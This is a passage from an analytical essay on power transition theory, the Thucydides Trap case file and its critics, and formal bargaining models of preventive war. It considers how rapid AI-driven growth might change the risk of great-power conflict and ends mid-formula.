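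War may also cause some of the rapid change. Fogg measured power in the year a war began, so a shift counted as preceding the war could include soldiers called up after it started. Fogg acknowledged that states also arm when they expect an attack, but replied that the shift would still help predict war even if it did not cause it. If the historical pattern reflects mobilization, we can learn little from it about what would happen if AI suddenly made one economy grow faster.

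He also overstates how well his model predicts war. He reports a typical error below 0.06 and concludes that the model has strong predictive value. But war began in only about one observation in a thousand, so always predicting peace would give a typical error of about 0.03 on the same measure.

Even if Fogg's result is correct, it may not conflict with Alsharabati's. He estimated the risk in a single year, while her argument concerns the whole period near parity. Doubling the growth gap roughly halves that period, so it raises the total risk of the transition only if it more than doubles the yearly risk.

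For a pair in Fogg's stricter group, with a yearly risk of 4.4% and power shifting at a tenth of the fastest rate in his data, the coefficient in the third row implies that doubling the speed would raise the yearly risk to about 5%. The pair would spend half as many years at parity, so its total risk would fall by more than 40%. But in another regression, Fogg let the effect of speed vary with relevance, and it was up to about ten times as large for the most relevant pairs. With an effect that large, doubling the speed would add five or six percentage points to the yearly risk, and the total risk would rise slightly despite the shorter window. The calculation is crude, but it shows that Fogg's data could support the view that a faster shift raises the total risk over the transition or the view that it lowers it.

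### Expected shifts in power

A leader considering preventive war cares about how strong a rival will become, which the rival's past growth only partly indicates. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, therefore used a statistical model to estimate states' future power and, from that, each state's chance of winning a later war. A state became more likely to start a war against a rival when the rival's expected chance of winning a later war rose.

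This is better evidence of a preventive motive than Fogg's, because it links the expected gain to an attack on the state that is gaining. Bell and Johnson also reduced the problem of wartime mobilization by using a forecast instead of the observed shift. But their model estimates what leaders could reasonably have expected, which may differ from what they believed. The difference could be large for AI, because a government might expect a rival to make a breakthrough while the rival's output and military strength still show no change. The danger could then begin well before parity, and a short parity window would offer less protection.

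*Commitment Problems*, another chapter of the textbook that includes *The Balance of Power and War*, explains that a declining state would see war as a good option only if the expected shift in power looked large and nearly inevitable, and other conditions also held.

### What the samples can say about two nuclear powers

Most of the world's states are small, so most pairs in the large samples are pairs of small states. Fogg's list of wars near parity includes Honduras and Nicaragua in 1918 and Uganda and Kenya in 1973. Such cases can show whether closeness in power affects conflict in general, but they are much weaker evidence about a contest to set the rules of world trade and diplomacy, in which both sides have allies, large economies and weapons that could destroy the other. Fogg recognized that nuclear weapons are hard to compare with conventional power, and CINC does not count them.

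The great-power samples have more suitable states but mostly cover years before 1945. Houweling and Siccama (1992) found that 14 of the 20 top-ranking states that went through a transition also fought another top-ranking state in the same period. Three of the six that did not were the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1966 and 1975, and Houweling and Siccama attributed their peace to nuclear deterrence. That explanation is plausible, but the three cases are linked and come from a single decade.

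According to *The Topography of Geopolitics* in The Strategy Bridge, the Soviet Union overtook the United States on the CINC measure in the late 1960s, and China reached parity with the United States in 2004. Neither event led to a major war. The article doubts that CINC reflects real power, because it counts size and ignores efficiency. The Soviet case is weak evidence that nuclear weapons make overtaking safe, because the Soviet Union may never have really caught up, and even if it did, about half of the overtakings among the strongest states in Houweling and Siccama's data were also peaceful.

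Nuclear weapons may also change the kind of conflict that follows. Fogg counted any use of military force as a war, even if few people died. His list of wars near parity includes the United States and the Soviet Union in 1958, although most people would not say they fought a war that year. This seriously weakens his results as evidence of how likely a major war is. They are more relevant to a limited clash between nuclear powers, but they cannot show how likely such a clash would be to escalate.

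## The Thucydides Trap and other lists of historical cases

Graham Allison and his colleagues at Harvard compiled the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), which covers sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve of them ended in war. Allison has used that count to argue that war between the United States and China is more likely than most people think.

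### The Harvard case file

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the project aims to find every such case since 1500. Its terms "ruling power" and "rising power" are looser equivalents of Organski's dominant state and challenger. A state can count as ruling because it leads a region, as the Hapsburgs did in sixteenth-century Europe, or a single domain, as Britain did at sea. The supposed cause of war is a rapid shift in the balance of power between the ruling state and a rival that could displace it. The project defines war as a military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year.

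The researchers found cases by reading broad histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and noting every competition between a rising and a ruling power that the historians identified. They then compared what they found with the leading accounts of each case, and followed *The New Cambridge Modern History* where the accounts differed significantly.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
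|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| First half of 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | Hapsburg–Valois wars |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Ottoman–Hapsburg wars |
| First half of 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Thirty Years' War |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Anglo-Dutch wars |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | Four wars, 1689–1763 |
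| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Great Britain | France | Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars |
| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Crimean War |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Franco-Prussian War |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | Wars with China and with Russia |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | First World War |
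| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Second World War |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Second World War |
| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s onwards | Britain and France | Germany | No war |

The cases overlap. The Second World War accounts for two of the twelve wars. In the 1520s the Hapsburgs were the rising power against France and the ruling power against the Ottomans. The two rivalries affected each other, since Francis I of France sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan after Charles V defeated him.

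The Belfer Center also reports that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria, though those six include both world wars. So even if such rivalries usually end in war, most wars start in other ways.

The case histories don't support a general rule about who attacks. Sweden was the rising power in 1630, when Gustavus Adolphus invaded northern Germany because he thought the Hapsburgs were about to hem him in, and England was rising when it declared war on the Dutch in 1652. But France was the ruling power when it pushed its allies to invade Hapsburg lands in the 1520s, and so were Britain and France when they declared war on Russia over its advance against the Ottoman Empire. The Crimean War that followed also showed that everyone had badly overrated Russia. Its army was larger than the British and French armies combined, but lost because its technology and organization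 were so backward.

### Three disputed entries

For most of the fifteenth century, Portugal led Europe in exploration and overseas trade. Columbus's voyage of 1492 gave Spain a claim to lands that Portugal also wanted, and in the Belfer Center's account the balance between them changed almost overnight. Spain asked Pope Alexander VI to arbitrate, and he gave Spain any new lands west of a line through the Atlantic. Portugal refused to accept the line, and in 1494 the two governments agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas to move it farther west. Portugal could not easily afford a war, and both sides remembered an inconclusive one in the 1470s. The Belfer Center considers the threat of excommunication, which would have damaged either monarch's legitimacy, the most important reason they avoided war.

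This was probably not a power transition in Organski's sense. Spain had a much larger population, so by his measure Portugal was probably never the stronger state. The peace also ended in 1580, when Philip II of Spain sent an army into Portugal to enforce his claim to its throne. Few historians would attribute that invasion to the rivalry of Columbus's time, but the project has no rule for how long a peace must last to count, and its Ottoman entry runs from 1526 to 1699.

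The Belfer Center's date for the rivalry between Britain and the United States, the early twentieth century, is a problem because the American economy had passed Britain's decades earlier. In Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of reviews in the *Texas National Security Review*, the Oxford scholar Rosemary Foot repeats Steve Chan's objection that Germany was not competing for first place because the United States was already ahead. This objection also applies to Organski and Kugler's test. An earlier date would still leave the Anglo-American case peaceful, but the First World War might have to come off the list.

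Allison thinks Britain kept the peace by making concessions to the United States. In *Thucydides and the Tragedy of Athens*, a review of Allison's book, Maurer (2017) cites the dispute over Alaska's border, in which Britain conceded at Canada's expense. Maurer objects that the same policy today could mean abandoning America's Asian allies. If Organski was right that the United States was satisfied with the British-led order, the case is also a poor guide to how a dissatisfied challenger would behave, since it might accept a concession and still want different rules.

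The project lists the Cold War as a "no war" case, which depends on how it defines war. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea, but probably too few died to meet the project's threshold, and wars fought through allies do not count. This definition is reasonable, but it means that a "no war" case can include years of proxy fighting in which huge numbers of people died. Including the Cold War also assumes that the Soviet Union came close to catching up with the United States, which is doubtful.

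### How recoding changes the rate

Other critics want to add cases. Foot points out that China, Germany and Japan all overtook the Soviet Union in size in the late twentieth century, and that the list leaves out Japan's economic challenge to the United States from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, mentions China overtaking Japan. None of these shifts led to war. The table below applies several possible changes to the original list, one at a time.

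| Change to the list | Wars | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Leave out Portugal and Spain | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| Leave out the Cold War | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| Count the Cold War as a war because of its proxy wars | 13 | 16 | 81% |
| Leave out Britain and Germany before 1914 | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| Count the Second World War once | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| Add the five peaceful shifts named by Foot and Hanania | 12 | 21 | 57% |
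| Keep only rivalries since 1945 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Japan's challenge to the United States has the best claim to be added to the list. Foot cites a finding that 68% of Americans in 1990 thought Japan's economic threat was greater than the Soviet military one, and some scholars expected Japan to become a full military power. But Japan was an American ally, and its economy never caught up with America's. Cases in which a country overtook the Soviet Union are weaker candidates, since the Soviet Union did not lead the world. However, the Belfer Center includes Germany's rise past Britain and France in the 1990s, which Neville Morley, a classicist at Exeter and another reviewer in Jackson's roundtable, finds one of the least plausible entries. It would be hard to exclude the Japanese and Soviet cases under a rule loose enough to include that one.

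Even without any recoding, sixteen cases is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from a large number of similar rivalries, twelve wars would be compatible with a true rate of war anywhere from about 48% to 93%. They were not drawn at random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Students and faculty at NYU repeated Harvard's project, last updating their results in September 2025. They used the same variables and literature but found 21 cases instead of 16, which suggests that the selection rule leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. They then set aside three cases as mainly dynastic or religious, because such quarrels have no equivalent between the United States and China. NYU counted 12 wars in the remaining 18 cases, or 67%. Removing two such cases from Harvard's list left 10 wars in 14 cases, or 71%.

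The principle is sensible but hard to apply consistently. NYU's version of the Harvard list still includes the wars between the Ottomans and the Hapsburgs and Sweden's part in the Thirty Years' War, which Gustavus paid for partly by presenting himself as the champion of the Protestants. Removing those two as well would lower Harvard's rate of war to 8 in 12, or 67%. All four cases were wars, so removing them could only lower the rate.

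NYU puts more weight on the absence of war in the most recent cases, which it attributes to nuclear deterrence, trade and international rules. It expects any conflict between the United States and China to take the form of economic pressure, cyber operations or, at worst, a proxy war. Two cases can't support that much confidence. Even if three in four such rivalries ended in war, two in a row would end peacefully one time in sixteen. One of the two cases is also between allies, with Germany on one side and Britain and France on the other, so the Cold War is the only recent case on Harvard's list that closely resembles the present one. Hanania's argument for the same conclusion is broader because he also cites the general decline of war between states.

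### Missing comparisons and Allison's replies

Hanania identifies three faults in Allison's work: unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias.

Definitions of the Trap differ. *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, an article against applying the idea to China, describes it as a claim about states that reach parity or overtake a rival. The Belfer Center defines the cause as a rapid shift that could displace the ruling power, which could happen well short of parity. Sweden, for instance, had a modern army of 45,000 men in 1630 but far fewer people than the Hapsburg lands. NYU objects that the project never defines "rising" and "ruling" in measurable terms. The Belfer Center replies that scholars have no agreed measure of national power, and that any assessment requires judgements about things like a government's competence. This is true, but relying on such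 judgements makes the list harder for others to check.

The Harvard count also can't confirm or refute Organski's theory, because it doesn't sort the cases by whether the two states were at parity or whether the rising one was dissatisfied. DiCicco treats the theory as a separate framework in the 2020 roundtable on Chan's book.

An omitted variable is a factor left out of the analysis that could explain the result. Many of the rivals in the case file were neighbours with disputed borders or competing claims to a throne. France and the Hapsburgs both claimed Navarre, Burgundy and Milan, and might well have fought over them even if their relative power had not changed.

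The Belfer Center responds to concerns about selection bias by saying that it tried to include every case, not a sample. It cites a handbook of political methodology for the view that standard selection problems do not arise when every case is included. But the project is still looking for additional cases, so the list may be incomplete, which weakens this response. Historians may also be more likely to describe a relationship as a contest between a rising and a ruling power if it ended in war.

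A complete list would still lack a comparison group. To show that rising powers make war more likely, Allison would need to know how often great powers fought when neither was displacing the other. As a rough comparison, unequal pairs of major powers in Houweling and Siccama's data fought in 23% of periods lasting about twenty years. If that chance applied independently in each period, a pair would have a 54% chance of fighting at least once in sixty years and a 73% chance in a century. Some of Harvard's rivalries lasted that long, so part of the 75% may reflect only the length of the rivalries. Length is a weaker explanation for war in the shorter ones, such as that between France and Prussia.

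Allison answered his critics in an appendix to *Destined for War* called "Seven Straw Men". As Hanania reports, the fifth is the complaint that the data set is too small to support claims about laws or regularities. Allison agreed, and wrote that he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not propose iron laws or compile data for statisticians. Hanania rightly finds this inconsistent, because Allison had also written in *The Atlantic* that, judging by the historical record, war was "more likely than not". An author can use sixteen cases to explore how rivalries lead to war, but if he uses them to estimate the odds of war, the usual objections to small and selective samples apply.

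According to Maurer, Allison grants that economic interdependence makes war less likely and takes seriously the argument that nuclear weapons make great-power war irrational. Nearly all of the rivalries that ended in war came before nuclear weapons, so accepting that argument should move his estimate for the United States and China below 75%.

The reviewers in Jackson's roundtable were divided. Hugh White, an Australian strategist, supports Allison but relies little on the count. He argues that countries often go to war without wanting to, because each expects the other to back down and holds out until it would lose too much prestige by retreating. He thinks that happened in July 1914 and that Washington and Beijing hold similar beliefs about each other now. Mira Rapp-Hooper agrees that a major power shift makes conflict more likely but thinks war usually also requires misperception or an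 accident. She finds it hard to name a declining power that attacked for purely preventive reasons, and notes that ruling states have rarely stopped a competitor's rise for good.

Hanania suspects that the Trap is popular because it justifies large American military budgets. White, however, uses it to argue that America should accept China as at least an equal in Asia. People can use the idea to support either policy, so its political uses are weak evidence of whether it is true.

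### What Thucydides wrote

Allison named the Thucydides Trap after a sentence usually translated as saying that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. Morley objects that the Greek is closer to "compelled" or "forced". He adds that scholars still debate which kinds of cause Thucydides meant to distinguish, and that the narrative repeatedly leads readers to consider how events could have gone differently. He thinks this reading suits Allison's argument better, since Allison does not think war with China is inevitable either. Allison's *Destined for War* also stresses at the end that the Athenians made free choices.

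Thucydides also gave reasons for the war besides fear. Foot lists pressure from allies, the refusal of the Athenian leader Pericles to give way over the city of Megara, and various grievances. She notes that Thucydides offered no direct evidence that fear was Sparta's main motive. The historian Donald Kagan rejects fear as the main motive, and little other evidence survives to check the claim against.

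Even if Thucydides was right about Sparta, that would add only one case, but the uncertainty about Sparta's motives does affect the theory. The war was preventive if Sparta fought mainly because it feared a stronger Athens, but if Sparta fought because of pressure from its allies, the war might have happened regardless of how fast Athens was growing.

### Speed in the case histories

The project treats a rapid shift as the cause in every case, so its count can't show whether a faster shift is more dangerous than a slower one. A few of the histories are detailed enough to be useful.

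The Belfer Center reports that Prussia produced half as much iron and steel as France in 1860 and more than France ten years later. That implies a growth gap of about 7% a year, fast enough to cross the parity window in under six years. The two countries went to war in 1870, about when Prussia drew level. Bismarck wanted a war to bring the southern German states into a union, and French leaders thought one could limit Prussia's rise. The short parity window did not prevent war. However, Prussia's power also grew through conquest, as annexations after its victories over Denmark and Austria helped raise its population to almost four-fifths of France's.

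Spain's gain on Portugal in 1492 was even more sudden, but it led to a treaty. Much of Spain's gain was a claim to land that no European state yet held, and the two governments could divide it with a line on a map. It would have been harder to compensate France for a united Germany on its border. Whether the rivals had something they could divide may have mattered more than how fast power was shifting.

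Germany's naval build-up before 1914 shows how a challenger can have reason both to hurry and to avoid attention. Maurer writes that German leaders feared Britain would destroy their fleet before it was strong enough to defend itself. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow told the Kaiser that they had to get through the next few years without provoking anyone, and compared Germany to Athens building its walls while Sparta watched. Britain did not attack, but by 1909 fear that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding had caused a public panic and demands for a crash programme in reply. Faster building would have shortened the period when the German fleet was vulnerable, but the suspicion of it made Britain more alarmed during that period.

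### Declining states with a plan for quick victory

In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) compares twelve cases between 1860 and 1945 in which the power of rival great powers either converged or diverged, and asks why only some led to war. Because rising states have good reason to wait, he looks for the conditions under which a declining state would attack.

He names three conditions. The decline must seriously weaken the state's ability to win a later war. The declining state must also expect to win quickly and with acceptable losses if it fights now. And the rising state must fail to offer enough compensation, such as better terms of trade, technology or limits on its own arms.

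Lee argues that all three depend on the declining state's military strategy. With an attrition strategy, an army wears the enemy down in a series of frontal battles, which is slow and expensive even when it works. Attrition also depends mostly on troops and equipment, which the rising state can count, so it can judge how much it needs to concede. With a maneuver strategy, an army goes around or breaks through the enemy's front and disrupts its command and communications, as Germany did in France in May 1940. Maneuver can win quickly but needs surprise, so the attacker has to conceal its plan. The rising state therefore underestimates the danger and concedes too little.

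The declining state's strategy correctly predicted whether the shift would lead to war in the large majority of the twelve cases. Twelve is again a small number, and causation could run the other way, since a government that already intends to attack has a strong reason to look for a plan that promises a quick win. Still, Lee's comparison has an advantage over Allison's because it includes peaceful and violent shifts from the same period and is designed to explain the difference between them.

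If Lee is right, rapid decline gives a state a motive for war but not the means, so a state losing ground very fast may do nothing because it sees no way to win. Lee also doubts that total output matters much in a short war, because neither side has time to mobilize. A leading state considering an attack would then care less about when economic parity arrives than about when its best military plan would stop working.

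Lee contrasts this with Dale Copeland's theory that a declining state needs clear military superiority before it attacks if there are several great powers, because a long war would benefit the powers that stayed out, but may attack a near equal if there are only two. By that reasoning, parity is more dangerous in a two-power contest than it was among the several great powers of Europe, where most of Harvard's cases took place. Lee replies that states have often decisively defeated equal or stronger opponents.

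### Rising powers that slow down

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) that great powers tend to become more aggressive when a long boom gives way to a long slowdown. The boom raises the country's ambitions and alarms its rivals. When growth fades, the government faces discontent at home and can no longer expect to get what it wants by waiting, so it uses money and force to secure markets and resources abroad. His examples include the United States in the 1890s and Russia before its war with Japan in 1904. In *Danger Zone* (2022), he and the historian Hal Brands applied the idea to Germany before 1914, Japan before 1941 and China today.

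Beckley's argument offers an answer to Levy's objection that a challenger should wait, because a challenger that expects to peak has no reason to wait. But his list mostly shows slowing powers expanding rather than fighting the dominant state. In 1898, for instance, the United States went to war with Spain, a much weaker country.

Beckley's argument implies that a boom from faster growth could be fairly safe while it lasts and dangerous afterwards. A challenger that overtook the leader quickly and kept growing would worry Beckley less than one that came close and then stalled. The challenger's expectations would also matter, since a government that foresaw a slowdown might act before it arrived.

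The First World War appears to support all of these accounts. Allison treats Germany as a rising power that threatened Britain. Lee treats it as a declining power that attacked because it feared Russia, and Foot notes that several prominent scholars agree. Brands and Beckley treat it as a power near its peak that saw its rivals closing in. Counting the war on each list can't show which account is right. In Lee's reading and in Brands and Beckley's, Germany attacked because it expected its position to get worse, and a faster shift in power would strengthen that motive.

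### Xi, Trump and the phrase

China's leaders at first rejected the comparison. In a 2015 speech in the United States, Maurer writes, Xi Jinping said the two countries were not destined to fall into such a trap. China's official news agency said that applying the idea to US–China relations was like doctors basing their practice on an ancient Greek physician.

Xi used the phrase himself when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He asked whether the two countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap" and create a new model for relations between major powers, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The interpreter's version in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026) includes the same question.

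Trump took Xi's mention of the Thucydides Trap as a remark about American decline. He said Xi had "very elegantly" called the United States a declining nation, and claimed that Xi meant the years under Joe Biden (Good Morning America, 2026). The Chinese account of the talks does not mention decline, but the comparison implies it by casting China as Athens and the United States as Sparta. *The Folly of the Thucydides Trap* (Yu, 2026), a commentary for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, dismissed the phrase as an overhyped and lazy cliché.

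Xi answered his own question at the White House on 24 September, saying that the Trap "can be overcome", according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). He accepted that the two countries compete but wanted a race in which each tries to catch up with the other, not a wrestling match that one must lose. He also called for regular talks between their armed forces and better ways to prevent and handle crises.

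Public remarks like these are weak evidence of what either leader believes about the odds of war, but they show that both governments know the theory. That knowledge could affect whether its predictions come true. Morley worries that leaders who take the warning seriously may arm and react more aggressively, while Allison hopes it will make them more careful.

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Trump in May that Taiwan was the most important issue between the two countries and that mishandling it could bring "clashes and even conflicts".

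## Bargaining models of when a shift in power leads to war

A war over Taiwan would greatly harm both the United States and China, and both governments know it. Both should therefore prefer a settlement that gave each side about what it could expect to get from fighting, without the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon began his explanation of war by asking why rational governments don't always reach such a settlement.

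Political scientists have since built mathematical models of states that bargain while power shifts between them. We can use these models to work out how large and how fast a shift must be before no bargain can hold, but not how often such wars happen. The models describe a rising state and a declining one, which is usually the dominant state but could be the challenger if the leader were pulling away.

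### Why parity alone does not prevent a bargain

Suppose two states are in dispute over territory worth 100 points a year. The rising state has a one in three chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and war permanently destroys a fifth of the value. Fighting is worth about 27 points a year on average to the rising state and 53 to the declining one. Both states would be better off with any split that gives the rising state between 27 and 47 points than with war.

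Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, counts a state as dissatisfied if it would gain more by fighting than by living with the status quo. This is close to Organski's idea of a state that gets less than its power entitles it to, but more precise. If the rising state holds only 20 of the 100 points, it is dissatisfied. The declining state can still keep the peace by offering 27, which leaves it with 73 points instead of the 53 it could expect from war. Powell shows that a fully informed state would always rather make such a concession, however large, than fight, because it keeps everything that the war would have destroyed.

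Parity plays no special part in this. War would destroy 20 points, so the range of acceptable splits is 20 points wide whether the two states are equal or one is far stronger. Powell (1996) notes that formal models disagree about the role of parity. Fearon found that the distribution of power has no effect on the likelihood of war. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman found that war is least likely when power is uneven, which supports Organski. They also found that dissatisfaction is unrelated to war, which does not support him.

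Governments may still fail to agree because each is unsure how strong or determined the other is, as in Reed's model. Powell thinks this is a poor explanation of some wars. In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. If uncertainty had been the main problem, learning more about his aims should have made a settlement easier.

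Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, and Taiwan may look like one. Powell replies that two states could still do better than war, for example by drawing lots that give each side the same odds it would have of winning the war. But the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

### The commitment problem and Powell's condition

A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept the promise. Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. Fearon argued that preventive war comes from this commitment problem, the inability to make binding promises, and not from unequal growth in itself.

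In the same example, suppose the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 33% to 62% next year and then stay there. It could then expect about 49 points a year from fighting, so it will accept nothing less from next year on. The most it can offer the declining state for peace is all 100 points this year and about 51 in each later year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect about 53 points every year.

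Which of these is better depends on how much the declining state cares about the future. Suppose it values each year's benefits at 96% of the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.96). Receiving 100 points a year forever is then worth 2,500 points today. Fighting now is worth about 1,333 points and the best possible peace about 1,316, so the declining state attacks even though both sides know exactly what is happening.

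Powell's general condition uses four quantities:

- B is the present value of everything there is to divide, now and in the future.
- D is the value to the declining state of fighting now.
- R is the value to the rising state of fighting next year.
- δ is the discount factor.

The rising state will never accept less than R next year, because it could get R by fighting. From next year on, it can therefore leave the declining state at most B − R. In today's terms that is worth δ(B − R). Even if the declining state also receives the whole of this year's stakes, peace is worth at most B − δR to it, because this year's stakes and the discounted value of all later ones add up to B. The declining state attacks if D is greater than that, so war must come if

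D + δR > B.

In the example, D is 1,333 and δR is 1,184. Their sum, 2,517, slightly exceeds the 2,500 points available, so no bargain can give each state as much as it could take by force.

In terms of the odds, war must come when δp′ − p is greater than d/(1 − d), where p is the rising state's chance of winning now, p′ is its chance next year, and d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. Smaller shifts are therefore dangerous when war destroys less. For very patient states, war must come if the rising state's chance of winning rises in a year by more than 25 percentage points when war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, or by more than about 5 points when it would destroy a twentieth.

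Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, applied the same reasoning to revolutions and civil wars. His 2006 article extended it to two other causes of war between states. One is the advantage of striking first. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent a chance to attack, which shifts power just as economic growth does. When a fifth of the stakes is at risk of destruction, patient states can't avoid war if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first.

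The other is a dispute over something that is itself a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Fearon had shown that if each concession changes the balance only slightly, the weaker side will keep giving ground and the two will never fight. But if a single concession would change the balance abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might, the weaker side may prefer to fight rather than concede.

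Powell's condition relies on the strong assumption that war settles the matter for good, so the declining state can lock in its present advantage. Organski and Kugler's "phoenix factor" suggests otherwise, since they found that defeated countries regained their lost ground in less than two decades. With a discount factor of 0.96, the first 20 years account for only about 56% of the value of all future years. A victory whose gains lasted only that long would be worth much less than the model assumes, and the declining state would have less reason to attack.

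The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. But Powell shows that a faction that expects victory to keep it in power may choose war even when a settlement would be better for its country.

### Can slow shifts cause war?

Powell's condition requires a large, rapid shift in power, whereas industrial growth usually changes the balance slowly. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined power, and that a challenger half as strong as the dominant state grows 3 percentage points a year faster. Its chance of winning then rises by about 0.7 percentage points in a year. This shift would force patient states into war only if fighting destroyed less than about 0.7% of the stakes, and the wars Organski's followers study were far more destructive than that. By this reasoning, ordinary economic growth is too slow to create a serious commitment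 problem, so something else must explain those wars.

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, answers that a slow shift can cause war if it goes on for long enough. A declining state need not compare only this year with next year. It can look ahead to any later year T, when the rising state will be able to get R(T) by fighting. Even if the rising state accepted nothing at all until then, it would still have to end up with at least R(T), discounted over T years. War must therefore come if

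D + δᵀR(T) > B.

When T is one year, this is Powell's condition. Krainin's example uses the same numbers as above: a one in three chance of winning, a discount factor of 0.96 and a war that destroys a fifth of the stakes. To make war certain, a one-year shift must raise the rising state's chance of winning by 82%, while a twelve-year shift must raise it by only about 9% a year.

A rise of nine percent a year is steeper than it sounds because it is a rise in the chance of victory, not in power. The last column below converts this rise into a growth gap, using the same assumption about a state's chance of winning. In every row, the rising state starts half as strong as the declining one.

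| Length of shift | Yearly rise in chance of winning that makes war certain | Chance of winning at the end | Growth gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82% | 61% | 210% a year |
| 2 years | 38% | 63% | 86% a year |
| 5 years | 17% | 72% | 38% a year |
| 10 years | 10% | 88% | 30% a year |
| 12 years | 9% | 95% | 36% a year |

The rising state would be about 20 times as strong as its rival at the end of the twelve-year shift. No growth gap in the historical cases is nearly large enough to produce that ratio, so these particular numbers can't be used to defend power transition theory.

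If war destroyed only 5% of the stakes and governments had a discount factor of 0.99, a growth gap of about 3% a year for 20 years would be enough to cause preventive war, and the rising state would still be slightly weaker at the end. Small advantages in power may also matter more in war than the conversion assumes. If the odds of winning rose with the cube of the power ratio, the twelve-year shift would need a gap of about 11% a year instead of 36%. Krainin's result therefore shows that slow growth can cause preventive war in principle. Whether it has done so depends on how much leaders expected war to destroy and how much they cared about the distant future, both of which are hard to measure.

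Whether a longer shift in power makes war more likely depends on whether the total shift or the yearly rate is held fixed. If the total is fixed, spreading it over more years makes war less likely. In Krainin's example, an 85% rise in the chance of winning causes war if it happens in one year. The same rise spread over ten years does not meet the condition for war, because the two states' claims add up to about 2,150 of the 2,500 points. If the yearly rate is fixed, a longer shift is more dangerous, at least until the later years are too distant to matter much.

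AI could change both how fast power shifts and how much it shifts in total. If AI only brought forward an overtaking that would have happened anyway, the same shift would take fewer years, and war would become more likely in these models. If it caused only a short burst of rapid growth, the total shift might be too small to justify an attack. Rapid growth that continued would be the worst case for the declining state.

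Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. A declining state that expects the balance of power to hold steady for ten years and then jump in its rival's favor has little reason to fight at the start, because it can collect concessions in the meantime and attack when the jump is close. A widely expected breakthrough in AI might therefore cause a crisis just before it arrived, even if the two states had been at peace and at parity for years.

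These bargaining models provide no evidence in favour of a short parity window, because they assume that leaders go to war only on purpose, never by accident. They therefore can't be used to test Alsharabati's argument that slow transitions leave more time for an incident to start a war.

Powell's article also gives a reason to prefer a short window. If two equal states each held 50 of the 100 points and war would destroy a fifth of the value, each could expect 40 from fighting. Both would do better by fighting if each otherwise had to spend more than 10 points a year, indefinitely, on deterring the other, provided the winner could then stop spending. A quick transition might end such an arms race sooner, but rapid technical change could also make weapons go out of date faster, which would raise the yearly spending.

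Most of these models leave out a declining state's other options. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), mentions alliances and efforts to revive industry at home. He doubts that great powers will trust allies with their long-term security, and thinks industrial revival works better over the long run than the short run. A government with 20 years to respond can try both. Levy argues that the less time it has, the more its position resembles that of a state about to be attacked, and the stronger its incentive to use force. He also argues that the motive for preventive war depends on how far behind the state expects to fall, how likely it thinks a later war is, and whether it could win now at an acceptable cost.

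### Kim and Morrow on the moment of overtaking

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow deny that the moment of overtaking is special. They argue that a shift both states can foresee should affect the rising state's demands in the same way whether it brings that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's power. A rational state presses for changes whenever it can expect to get them, and its rival makes concessions along the way, so grievances should not build up until the two are equal and then lead to war.

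Their model covers a transition of fixed length, with the declining state stronger in the first half and the rising state stronger in the second. At each moment, the rising state can challenge the declining one, which can resist or submit. A war fixes the terms for the rest of the transition according to the balance of power when it is fought. If the declining state submits, it avoids the losses of war but will have to keep making larger concessions as it weakens.

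*War and Power*, a set of lecture notes, rebuilds the model and derives the moment at which the declining state stops resisting. If time runs from −1 to 1, with equality at 0, and neither state minds risk, that moment is

1 − √(12C/γ),

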